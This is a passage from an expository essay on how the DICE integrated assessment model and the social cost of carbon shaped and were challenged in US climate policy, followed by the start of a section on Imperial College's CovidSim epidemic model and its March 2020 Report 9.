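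Others had introduced errors when they adapted the model. Gary Yohe and colleagues used DICE in a 2004 paper in *Science* to argue that a modest carbon tax was cheap insurance against an uncertain climate. The code, which Yohe sent to Füssel, used a different discounting method from the one described in the paper. Füssel tested its formula on two hypothetical economies, one growing at 3 per cent a year for ten years and the other not growing at all. The first consumes about 15 per cent more in total, but the formula put the gap at 0.2 per cent. He concluded that the paper had probably understated the cost differences between policies by a factor of about a hundred. The paper had also tied two uncertain climate parameters together, so warming up to 2050 was almost the same whether climate sensitivity was 1.5 or 9 °C, although more detailed studies had found a wide range of warming for the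 same decades.

These are mistakes that a careful reader of the code could find, not structural objections, since Füssel accepted the model's basic approach for the sake of argument. He found them partly because the code was available. Wynne had objected that modellers in the IIASA energy study claimed the authority of openness when outsiders could not really check their work. Outsiders could check DICE, but for several years most of them seem to have assumed that someone else had done so.

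### The US government's number

Since 1993 an executive order has required US federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), a federal appeals court sent back a rule in 2008, partly because the agency had put no money value on the climate benefits. Agencies then began using their own figures, which varied widely. One Department of Transportation rule used both $2 and $33 a tonne, depending on whether it counted harm only in the United States or worldwide.

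In 2009 the US government set up a working group of twelve federal bodies to agree on common values for the social cost of carbon. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains that the group used DICE and two other IAMs, PAGE, by Chris Hope, and FUND, by Richard Tol, instead of building a new model. It chose these three because researchers often cited them and because they estimated the damage from warming in money, which more detailed models didn't do. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, who all took part, describe the process in *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis* (2013) and mention that the group left out a fourth model, WITCH, which researchers cited less often.

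The group gave all three models the same inputs in three areas:

- a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, fitted to the IPCC's 2007 range and central value
- five scenarios for population, output and emissions, each with equal weight
- constant discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent

It kept the modellers' own choices for everything else, including the damage functions, which differed greatly. DICE uses one smooth damage curve for the whole world. PAGE treats the exponent on temperature as uncertain, between 1 and 3, and adds a chance of catastrophe above a threshold. FUND calculates damages separately for each sector, and with its default settings, warming of up to about 3 °C benefits the world, partly because crops grow better with more carbon dioxide.

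The group ran three models with five scenarios and three discount rates, 10,000 times for each combination, which gave 45 distributions of the SCC. It then pooled the results for each discount rate, weighting every model and scenario equally. At 3 per cent, the median of the 150,000 runs was $14 a tonne, but a tail of high values raised the average to $21, and one run in twenty came out below −$9. The official values for emissions in 2010, in 2007 dollars, were the averages at each discount rate ($5 at 5 per cent, $21 at 3 per cent and $35 at 2.5 per cent) and the 95th percentile at 3 per cent, which was $65.

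A regulator multiplies these values by the tonnes that a rule avoids. A rule that avoided ten million tonnes in 2015 would have a climate benefit of $238 million at the central value for that year, and between $57 million and $728 million across all four values.

Pooling the models was a crude way to include structural uncertainty. A regulator who had used only DICE would have seen none of the disagreement over damages. But pooling covered only the differences between three models, which the working group had chosen because they were well known. The group acknowledged that it had not tested how much the results depended on the damage functions or the carbon cycles. *The Cost of Carbon Revisited*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, compared the method to making dinner from whichever cans were nearest on the shelf. A reader replied, also correctly, that three of the best groups in the field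 had built the models.

Officials used DICE's equations but not Nordhaus's preferred discounting. His 2016 estimate for emissions in 2020 was $37, about a fifth below the official central value at the time. With the government's 3 per cent rate, DICE would have given $87, about twice the official value.

By 2017, US rules with more than $1 trillion in total benefits had used the social cost of carbon in their analysis, though avoided warming was only part of those benefits. The working group had also promised regular updates, and in practice it updated its values when the modellers updated their models. It revised them in May 2013, after new versions of all three models had appeared in the peer-reviewed literature (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2015). The central value for 2015 rose from $24 to $37 (Howard, 2014, *Omitted Damages*), which meant that three small groups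 of academics had changed federal policy by revising their models.

Official use probably strengthened DICE's position in a partly circular way. The government chose the model because researchers cited it, and researchers then had a further reason to cite and criticise it because its results affected regulations. An economist with a different model could still publish an estimate of the social cost of carbon, but now had to explain why it differed from the government's. DICE shared this official role with PAGE and FUND, so its special place in academic work is probably due more to its public code than to official use.

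### Nordhaus's audit

*Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus 2018) compares the projections of the original 1992 program, which still ran on modern software, with those of the latest version. The latest version's 2015 figures for output, emissions, carbon dioxide and temperature were actual data, so the comparison tested a forecast made from mid-1980s data. The social cost of carbon (SCC) cannot be tested this way because nobody can observe it. The 1992 model had not reported one, so Nordhaus calculated it retrospectively.

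| Quantity | 2015, from the 1992 version | 2015, from the latest version | 2100, from the 1992 version | 2100, from the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output (trillion 2010 dollars) | 78 | 105 | 219 | 816 |
| Industrial emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 42.3 | 35.7 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| CO₂ in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | 670 | 854 |
| Warming (°C) | 1.16 | 0.85 | 3.20 | 4.29 |
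| SCC (2010 dollars per tonne) | 4.54 | 30.98 | 11.79 | 265.73 |

The 1992 model forecast atmospheric carbon dioxide almost exactly even though it overestimated emissions, so its errors must have offset each other. Its output forecast was much too low, partly because economists later switched from market exchange rates to purchasing power when comparing countries' incomes, which makes poor countries look richer. Most of the difference in projected output for 2100 arose because forecasters in the 1980s expected productivity growth to slow sharply, an assumption Nordhaus later dropped.

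To find out why the SCC had risen nearly sevenfold, Nordhaus replaced the parts of the 1992 model one at a time. The new carbon cycle raised the figure by 66 per cent and the new damage function by 59 per cent. The new utility function, which includes the discounting parameters, raised it by 47 per cent, the higher starting level of output by 36 per cent, and faster productivity growth by 15 per cent. Lower emissions per dollar reduced it by 9 per cent. No single change comes close to explaining the rise, but their effects multiply. Together, the economic changes raised the SCC by a factor of about 3.3 and the changes to the climate science by a factor of about 1.8.

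Nordhaus concluded that the economic parts of the model were the least precise and needed the most research. This is right for the model as a whole, but the largest revision to the social cost of carbon (SCC) came from the carbon cycle, and it was partly a change in the model's structure. In the early versions, carbon above the pre-industrial level left the air at a fixed rate. The 1999 version introduced three carbon reservoirs, and the 2016 version refitted them to match how long carbon stays in the air over thousands of years. The SCC can also change quickly. Nordhaus had reported a year earlier that the SCC for 2015 was $17 in the 2013 version and $31 in the 2016 version.

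In the audit, Nordhaus also checked whether a sensible estimate of uncertainty would have covered revisions this large. He divided each change between 1992 and 2016 by the standard deviation he had calculated for that quantity by varying the model's parameters. Most of the ratios were below one, including 0.93 for the SCC in 2015, but the ratios were 1.03 for output in 2100 and 1.22 for temperature in 2100. He concluded that the errors had been reasonably within the estimated bands. He also warned that the spread between different models, which reports often use as a measure of uncertainty, may be far too narrow. When he varied the parameters of DICE, 90 per cent of runs put warming in 2100 between 2.7 and 5.9 °C, a range of 3.2 °C. The average results of different models differed by only 0.6 to 2.1 °C, depending on the comparison.

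This is weaker support for the old forecasts than it may appear. Nordhaus calculated the standard deviations in 2007 and 2016, so they reflect much of what he had learned since 1992. He pointed out that the ratios may also understate the eventual error for 2100, since the latest projection is itself likely to be wrong. A standard deviation is also a poor guide to a lopsided quantity like the SCC. The 1992 value of $4.54 lies outside the 2016 version's 90 per cent band of $6 to $93.

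Comparing DICE with rival models would not have revealed the problem in the 1990s either. According to the Nordhaus audit, early estimates of the social cost of carbon from PAGE and FUND were close to the estimate from the 1992 version of DICE.

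## 2006 to 2026: what happened to the objections to DICE

In an October 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called on the world to cut emissions by about 3 per cent a year, starting almost at once. Most economists who used DICE or similar models favoured small cuts that would grow over several decades. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, attributed most of the disagreement to the interest rate.

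### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Stern had used PAGE instead of DICE, but few of his critics blamed the choice of model. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes Nordhaus, who traced Stern's result to "an extreme assumption about discounting". Both men used the same rule, *r* = ρ + η*g*, with different numbers. The table compares their values with the ones Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought most economists would accept.

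| Whose values | ρ (% a year) | η | *g* (% a year) | *r* (% a year) | Value today of $1 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 25 cents |
| DICE, 2016 version | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 cents |
| Nordhaus, around 2007 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 cents |
| Weitzman's typical economist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 cents |

The same harm therefore counted for more than 50 times as much under Stern's values as under Nordhaus's. Differences in time preference (ρ), in how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people (η) and in forecast growth (*g*) each explain roughly a third of the gap of 4.1 percentage points. Stern thought a person's wellbeing should count the same whenever they live, so he set ρ at 0.1 per cent, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that matched what investors earn.

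Weitzman illustrated what this meant for policy by asking whether the world should give up 1 per cent of its output now to avoid losing 5 per cent of its output a century from now. Under Stern's values, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, with growth of 2 per cent, it is about a tenth of the cost, and the future loss would have to reach about 55 per cent of output to justify the spending. Stern's choice of η = 1 matters a great deal because growth then raises the discount rate just enough to offset the growth in the size of the loss, so a given share of output is worth almost the same in any century.

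This objection concerned parameters, since anyone who preferred Stern's values could enter them in DICE and rerun it. Better data could not settle it, because the two sides disagreed about whether markets or ethics should determine the discount rate. But Weitzman suspected that part of Stern's case was not really about discounting. The review contained many passages about catastrophes that its model could not represent, and he thought Stern's worry about them had come in "through the back door", as unusually low values of ρ and η. If he was right, Stern had expressed a concern about the model's structure by changing its parameters.

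Economists have since moved some way towards Stern on discounting. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which experts on discounting gave an average rate of 2.3 per cent, closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. Published estimates of the SCC still used 3.4 per cent on average.

### Weitzman and the worst outcomes

Weitzman's own objection was structural. Economists who allow for uncertain growth usually assume they know how uncertain it is. Suppose they know exactly that consumption growth averages 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. With η = 2, and before applying any time preference, a guaranteed extra dollar next year is worth about 96 cents today, because people will probably be slightly richer.

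Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, concluded that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can easily matter more than discounting. Economists have to estimate the mean and spread of the bell curve of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations, which replaces the bell curve with a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks much more slowly. Some of those outcomes leave people with almost nothing, and an extra dollar is then extraordinarily valuable. When Weitzman averaged over all the outcomes, the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar became infinite. The result became known as the dismal theorem, since it implies that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

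Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. The other is that, as consumption falls towards zero, its probability shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. This happens if the tail is very fat or if people strongly dislike risk, which means a high η. Nordhaus took the probability of a very low consumption level *c* to be proportional to *c*ᵏ, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The probability multiplied by the utility is then proportional to

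*c*^(1 − η + *k*)

With η = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 the exponent is zero, and the total over all low values of *c* is finite. With η = 3.5 and *k* = 1 the exponent is −1.5, and the total is infinite. The conclusion therefore depends on η and *k*, and nobody knows either value well. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they would have no bearing on how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. He found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply in ancient climates, which he thought put an upper limit on climate sensitivity, or in historical collapses in consumption.

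This is a convincing answer to the claim that the expected loss is infinite. It is a weaker answer to the claim that rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, which Nordhaus accepted could sometimes be true. Weitzman pursued that more modest claim in a later paper, Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*. He compared fat and thin tails for climate sensitivity, and he replaced the quadratic damage function with a steeper one:

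*D* = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*T* / 20.46)² + (*T* / 6.081)^6.754)

The first term in *T* gives roughly the same damages as DICE. Weitzman chose the second so that the world would lose half its output at 6 °C of warming and 99 per cent at 12 °C.

| Warming (°C) | Loss with the quadratic term only (% of output) | Loss with Weitzman's extra term (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
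| 4 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 50 |
| 12 | 26 | 99 |

The two curves are almost the same at 2 °C, the only part of the range with much evidence. The fat-tailed and thin-tailed distributions of warming also differ mainly at the extremes. If greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, median warming would be 4 °C, and both distributions would give about a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 6 °C. The chance of exceeding 12 °C would be 1.9 per cent with the fat tail and about one in 100,000 with the thin one.

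Each assumption makes the other matter more. If the 1.9 per cent chance is considered on its own, as a chance of exactly 12 °C, and η is 2, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 0.65 per cent of consumption with the quadratic function and 65 per cent with the steeper one. Weitzman presented his numbers as a stress test, and his losses at 6 and 12 °C are guesses, since nobody has observed such warming. The quadratic curve's losses at those temperatures are also guesses, but they attract less notice.

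Other modellers adopted the steeper damage function, which requires only one new line in the DICE program. The more radical part of the objection, that nobody knows the right probability distribution, can't be added to the program in this way.

### Pindyck and the modellers

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed any use of these models for policy. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called them "close to useless". He developed the argument in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), which a journal published alongside replies.

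Pindyck's central objection was that economists had no theory to predict the shape of the damage function and no data on what happens to an economy in the decades after 5 °C of warming. They had studied the effects of weather, but only for small changes over short periods. A common response was to give the coefficients probability distributions and run the model thousands of times with random draws. Pindyck thought this achieved nothing, because the modeller has to invent the distributions and the equation is arbitrary. For example, a quadratic and a cubic curve that both put the loss at 2.1 per cent of output at 3 °C give losses of 8.5 and 17 per cent at 6 °C. Drawing the quadratic's coefficient at random cannot show which curve is right.

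Pindyck also thought the models hardly mattered to the estimates. Nordhaus had estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a tonne, while Stern's recommendations implied more than $200. Pindyck attributed nearly all of the difference to the discount rate, and concluded that choosing a rate largely settled the estimate. He compared the models with those behind *The Limits to Growth*, which he thought the public had trusted largely because they required a computer. He acknowledged, however, that the builders of IAMs tried harder to use science and economics.

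He proposed asking experts about catastrophes directly. In his example, climate change has a 20 per cent chance of cutting output by 10 per cent in fifty years' time, a 10 per cent chance of cutting it by 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of cutting it by 50 per cent. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5, or 7.5 per cent of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them gives an average SCC. The method is easy to follow, but it still needs a discount rate. The present value of a loss fifty years away is about seven times as high at Stern's 1.4 per cent as at Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent.

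In their replies, the modellers discussed both the models and what governments need. John Weyant of Stanford University argued that the uncertainty came more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models. Weyant (2014) had earlier described how the models had been useful in policy discussions despite that uncertainty.

*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock 2015) compared the government's use of IAMs with five alternatives, including expert judgement, on criteria that matter to regulators. It found that each alternative failed several of them, such as being easy to replicate and likely to survive in court. The journal version, *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock 2017), describes a case that shows how strong the legal pressure to use the SCC had become. In 2014 a federal judge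 overturned the extension of a coal lease in Colorado because officials had said that no tool existed for measuring the climate costs. The judge pointed out that the government's own SCC was such a tool. An agency that left out the SCC now had to justify the omission, just as researchers had to justify departing from DICE.

Metcalf and Stock agreed with Pindyck about much of the uncertainty and doubted that economists would soon settle the discount rate or the treatment of catastrophes. They disagreed with him about damages, because they expected growing research on crops, health, labour and storms to give the equations better support. Their case for having an estimate of the social cost of carbon is strong, but it does not show that the existing estimate was right. Pindyck also wanted an estimate, but he objected to the authority that a complicated model gave it.

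### Changing DICE from within

Other critics kept DICE and altered it. This made their results easy to compare with Nordhaus's and hard to dismiss as the product of a strange model.

An early example was *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008). DICE has a single kind of consumption, so a richer world can make up for any loss of nature by producing more of everything else. Sterner and Persson divided consumption into market goods and things such as a healthy environment, which do not grow with the economy. As people get richer, these become scarcer relative to market goods and rise in value, which offsets some of the discounting. They found that this could justify deep emission cuts even with a discount rate like Nordhaus's.

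In 2015 Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern made three changes to DICE. In the standard model, warming takes a share of each year's output, and the economy mostly recovers apart from the lost investment. Dietz and Stern let warming also damage the sources of growth, such as capital and productivity, so that even small effects accumulate. If warming reduces growth from 2 to 1.8 per cent a year, output after 85 years is about 15 per cent lower. They also used a steeper damage function, taken from Weitzman, and a range of climate sensitivities that included some very high values. Together these changes made strong emissions controls the best policy, limiting warming to about 1.5 to 2 °C, even though Dietz and Stern kept Nordhaus's discounting parameters.

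Martin Hänsel and colleagues did something similar in 2020, but with less reliance on extreme outcomes, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*. They updated the carbon cycle, the temperature equations and the damage function, then ran the model with the values of ρ and η that individual experts on discounting had recommended. The best path met the 2 °C target for about three-quarters of those experts' values, and the 1.5 °C target for about a third.

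These papers show that DICE's structure did not force its users towards gradual cuts, which is a point in the model's favour. They also support Pindyck's complaint that a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs. Having to justify each change with evidence limits this freedom, and the evidence was better for some changes than for others.

The objection to DICE's climate equations was probably the strongest. In 2021 Dietz and three other economists compared the climate parts of several economic models with the models climate scientists use. In the scientists' models, most of the warming from a pulse of carbon dioxide occurs within about a decade, but in most of the economic models it took far longer. Few of the economic models accounted for oceans and forests absorbing a smaller share of emissions as they fill up. Both faults made estimates of the best carbon price too low.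 The delay in warming also exaggerated the influence of the discount rate by pushing the harm further into the future. This structural error may therefore have intensified some of the argument between Stern and Nordhaus, though neither side was discussing it.

Nordhaus accepted this criticism. In DICE-2023, he and Lint Barrage replaced the old carbon cycle with one adapted from FAIR, a simple climate model in which the absorption of carbon weakens as emissions accumulate. They also lowered the discount rate and changed how the model handles risk. They estimated the SCC for 2020 at about $66 a tonne if governments adopted no new policies, and about $50 on the best path. The 2016 version had given $43 in similar prices. Warming in 2100 on the best path fell from about 3.5 °C in the 2016 version to below 3 °C.

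The damage function is still a coefficient multiplied by *T*², but the coefficient rose from 0.00236 to about 0.0035, which raises the loss at 3 °C from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus made part of the increase to allow for tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change in the climate feeds on itself. A smooth curve has no thresholds, so they answered a structural objection by raising a parameter. They left out the lasting effects on growth that Dietz and Stern had introduced. Their treatment of the climate shows that they were willing to change the model's structure when scientists had agreed on a replacement, but economists had not yet agreed on one for damages.

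### What 1,823 estimates show

By 2020 economists had published so many altered versions of these models that their combined implications were unclear. To work them out, Frances Moore, Moritz Drupp and four colleagues started with 2,839 abstracts and narrowed them to 147 studies, published between 2000 and 2020, that contained 1,823 estimates of the SCC. They recorded 31 features of each estimate, including its discount rate and whether it included tipping points. The great majority of the studies made one or two structural changes to a simpler IAM and reported the effect on the SCC.

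To measure those effects, they listed nine structural changes and used the estimates with none of them as a reference group, which they described as similar to versions of DICE up to 2016. This practical choice treated the whole literature as departures from one model, which also reflected how the studies had been written.

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC) for emissions around 2020 averaged $132 a tonne in 2020 dollars, but the median was only $39. A few very high estimates pulled the average up, and the odds of including lasting damage to growth were about eight times as high for these as for the rest. Estimates with discount rates below 2.5 per cent averaged $231, and the others $107. Moore and colleagues compared results with and without each structural change, holding the discount rate and other features constant. Improving the climate equations, letting damages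 persist, adding tipping points to damages or treating nature as hard to replace each raised the SCC by roughly half. Giving more weight to losses suffered by poor people more than doubled it. Letting policymakers learn about the climate over time tended to lower it.

The next step was to divide up the variation in the estimates, after removing the differences between the average results of different papers.

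| Source of variation | Share of explained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25 |
| Choice of model, and uncertainty about models | 24 |
| Lasting damage to growth | 13 |
| Representation of the climate and carbon cycle | 7 |
| Parameters of the damage function | 6 |
| Nature as hard to replace | 5 |
| Learning | 5 |
| Uncertainty about population and the economy | 5 |
| How fast an extra dollar loses value (η) | 4 |
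| More weight for the poor | 3 |
| Everything else | 2 |

Discounting, η and the damage function's parameters, the three things economists had argued about most, account for only 35 per cent. The choice of model and the discount rate are almost equally important in this sample, although Pindyck had written that the choice of model made little difference by comparison. The other 65 per cent includes parameters as well as structure. The climate category includes climate sensitivity, which is a parameter, and "choice of model" covers every difference between DICE, PAGE and FUND, including their default numbers. The shares also depend on what researchers chose to vary. Tipping points in the climate account for almost nothing, partly because only about 2 per cent of the sample included them.

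In May 2022 Moore and colleagues sent a survey to 176 of the researchers who wrote the 147 studies and received 68 responses, 48 of them complete. About 83 per cent of respondents put the true SCC above what they believed the literature showed. On average, those who completed the survey estimated the literature's figure at $60 and their own best figure at $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to structural features that too few studies had included, and about a third to discounting and the parameters of the damage function. For each of the nine structural changes, the responses implied that between 58 and 69 per cent of estimates ought to include it, compared with between 2 and 23 per cent in the published literature.

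The respondents' figure of $60 was less than half the literature's actual average. Moore and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that some respondents may not have known the papers with the highest estimates, or may have had the official US figure of around $50 in mind. The second reason would mean that people who produce the estimates were anchored to the official figure, but the survey could not separate this from the other explanations.

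Finally, they built a new distribution that followed the experts' views more closely. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines hundreds of decision trees, to predict an estimate from its features. They then drew about 1,800 combinations of discount rates and model structures in the proportions the experts favoured, and used the trees to find the published estimates that best matched each one. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283 a tonne and a median of $185, with 90 per cent of values between $32 and $874.

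The random forest also separates the effect of structure from everything else. With the experts' discount rates and other preferred inputs, the median was $124 with none of the nine structural changes and $245 with all nine. Updating the inputs alone gives a figure nearly three times DICE's $43, and changing the structure then roughly doubles it.

The method has several weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the study. Few or no published studies combine several of the nine changes, so the trees average over partial matches and cannot show how the changes would interact. A tree may also ignore a feature entirely. In the paper's example, a request for estimates with damage to growth returned some without it. Replacing the random forest with a regression raised the average from $283 to $633, which suggests the exact figure deserves little confidence. The experts were also judging features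 that they and their colleagues had published, and only about a quarter of those invited completed the survey, though the team found no sign that those who replied were unusual. The conclusion that the literature's average is too low is more secure, because the survey supports it without the random forest.

### The official number after 2017

While economists altered DICE, the US government kept using the 2010 version. In 2015 the interagency group asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its method. According to *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Academies delivered detailed recommendations in early 2017, and weeks later President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its reports. Agencies still ran the same three models, but they counted only harm inside the United States and used higher discount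 rates, which reduced the social cost of carbon to a few dollars a tonne. The Biden administration restored the old method in 2021, with a central value of $51 a tonne in 2020 dollars.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced all three models in December 2023. Its new estimate used the FAIR climate model, new projections of population and growth, and three separate estimates of damages. Two of these added up harms from studies of individual sectors, such as crops, energy use and deaths from heat. The third was a single global curve, fitted to a survey of earlier studies and quadratic in temperature, as in DICE. At a discount rate starting at 2 per cent, the SCC for 2020 was $190 a tonne, compared with $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

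The EPA gave the critics their most thorough official answer. It changed the climate equations, lowered the discount rate and based most of its damage estimates on data, as Metcalf and Stock had hoped. Moore and colleagues found that its distribution was much closer to theirs than the old one was. The EPA's median was $157 against their $185, while three-quarters of the old official distribution lay below $52, compared with only a tenth of theirs. The largest remaining difference was in the upper tail, where they gave values above $350 a 27 per cent chance and the EPA's figures implied 17 per cent. They attributed this difference to features that the EPA had mostly left out, such as tipping points and lasting damage to growth.

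The new estimate also had different implications for policy. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) varied the shape of the damage function as well as its parameters, which Pindyck had said modellers failed to do. With settings consistent with the EPA's, the best path kept warming in 2100 in line with the Paris targets, and warming stayed below 2 °C even with pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions.

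The EPA's estimate was official policy for little more than a year. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order disbanding the interagency group again and directing the EPA to consider removing the SCC from federal decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to assign a monetary value to greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from vehicles.

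Part of the government's case resembled Pindyck's. In July 2025 five researchers chosen by the Department of Energy published a review of climate science that argued that estimates of the SCC depend so heavily on their assumptions that they provide little independent information. More than 85 scientists concluded in a long rebuttal that the review was unfit to inform policy. The point about assumptions is hard to dispute, since the EPA's own figure nearly triples between its highest and lowest discount rates. But Pindyck, who had made the same point, thought that the possibility of a catastrophe could justify strict limits on emissions even if no model could put a price on it. The federal appeals court that sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2008 had also considered the uncertainty, and found that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

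The SCC remained in use elsewhere. By 2024 California, Minnesota, New York, Canada and Germany had adopted official values for it, according to Moore and colleagues. Germany based its main figure of $223 a tonne on FUND, one of the three models the EPA had just retired, and gave extra weight to losses in poor countries.

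## 2020 to 2025: the Imperial College epidemic model

In March 2020, CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, took about a week to become the public's main reference for Britain's response to Covid-19, whereas DICE took nearly two decades to get from academic journals into American regulations. CovidSim is an individual-based model, meaning it simulates separate people and their contacts. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the Imperial team, had developed it in the 2000s to help governments plan for influenza pandemics.

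Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that there was never a single "Imperial Model" and listed seven that his team had used. Most of the public argument was about CovidSim, but the team used a simpler model, SirCovid, for most of its weekly work for the government. The best-known estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have achieved also later came from SirCovid.

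### How CovidSim works

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R₀ is its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune. Cases rise while R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. To stop an epidemic growing, a government therefore has to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of infections, which is half if R₀ is 2, 58 per cent if it is 2.4 and 75 per cent if it is 4.

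R₀ also determines how many people an uncontrolled epidemic reaches. If everybody mixes at random, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*)

With an R₀ of 2.4, *z* is 88 per cent. In CovidSim it was 81 per cent, probably because the simulated people do not mix at random. The program divides Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and populates them from census data. It assigns everyone to a household and most people to a school, university or workplace, and uses commuting data to set how far they travel. An infectious person can infect people at home, people at work or school, and strangers, most of whom live nearby. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) chose contact rates so that each of these three settings accounted for about a third of transmission. They made contacts in schools twice as frequent as elsewhere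 to reproduce the number of children who had caught influenza in past pandemics.

The simulated disease takes 5.1 days on average to cause symptoms, and people who recover stay immune for the period being studied. The team chose a distribution of infectiousness in which the most infectious fifth of people account for about 80 per cent of the total. About 4.4 per cent of infected people need a hospital bed, and 30 per cent of those need critical care, where half die. Overall, 0.9 per cent of infected people die, ranging from 0.002 per cent of children under ten to 9.3 per cent of people over eighty.

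The 0.9 per cent death rate came from a separate study of data from China, where official records missed most mild infections. In late January and early February, twelve flights took foreigners home from Wuhan, and health officials tested everyone on board. Ferguson explains that these tests indicated that about 1 per cent of the city's population was infected, which implied that official counts included only one infection in 19. His colleagues used this ratio to convert a death rate among recorded cases into one for all infections, then adjusted it for Britain's older population.

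Policies in CovidSim change the contacts of particular people. Under case isolation, 70 per cent of households comply, and an ill person in one of them cuts contacts outside the home by 75 per cent for a week. Under household quarantine, everyone living with that person also stays at home for two weeks. Half of households comply, and contacts inside the home double. Closing schools removes the contacts there but raises those in students' homes by 50 per cent. This detail is the main advantage of an individual-based model. Simpler "compartmental" models count only how many people are at each stage of the disease, and usually represent every policy as a cut in the average rate of contact. But the team had few good numbers for this detail. In a paper for the government on 25 February, the team described its estimates of the policies' effects, apart from school closure, as no more than plausible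 values.

### Report 9

The Imperial team's ninth report on the pandemic, published on 16 March 2020, compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1 until enough people have become immune. Suppression pushes R below 1 and keeps it there, if necessary until a vaccine arrives. The table gives results for Great Britain with an R₀ of 2.4.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
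|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine households and distance the over-70s, for three to four months | About 250,000 | 67 per cent lower than with no policy |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households and distance everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, distance everyone and close schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 | 1,200 to 5,700 |
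| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 |

Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in an emergency. The suppression results vary with how soon the government acts, with the threshold for action ranging from 60 to 400 new critical care cases a week. In these two-year simulations, distancing was switched on when cases rose and off when they fell, and it was in force for between 68 and 89 per cent of the time. When the team instead simulated ending the measures after five months, a large epidemic followed later in the year.

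Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They did not model a legal stay-at-home order. Their strictest package was closer to the measures Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March than to the order he gave on 23 March.

Newspapers mostly repeated the figure of 510,000 deaths. In July 2020 Ferguson told the New Statesman that this was "never really going to happen". He said the number that had really changed policy was 250,000, because it was the estimate for doing everything short of a lockdown, and hospitals could not have met the demand that came with it.

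The distinction matters for judging the model, because the larger figure could be approximated without it. If 81 per cent of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the disease and 0.9 per cent of those died, there would be about 475,000 deaths. *Science and policy in extremis* shows that government advisers were already planning in early March for a "reasonable worst case" with about 520,000 excess deaths. The 250,000 figure does depend on a model of how people's contacts change, as does the claim that even with the best mitigation, Britain would need eight times as many critical care beds as it could provide.

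### Why this model became the public one

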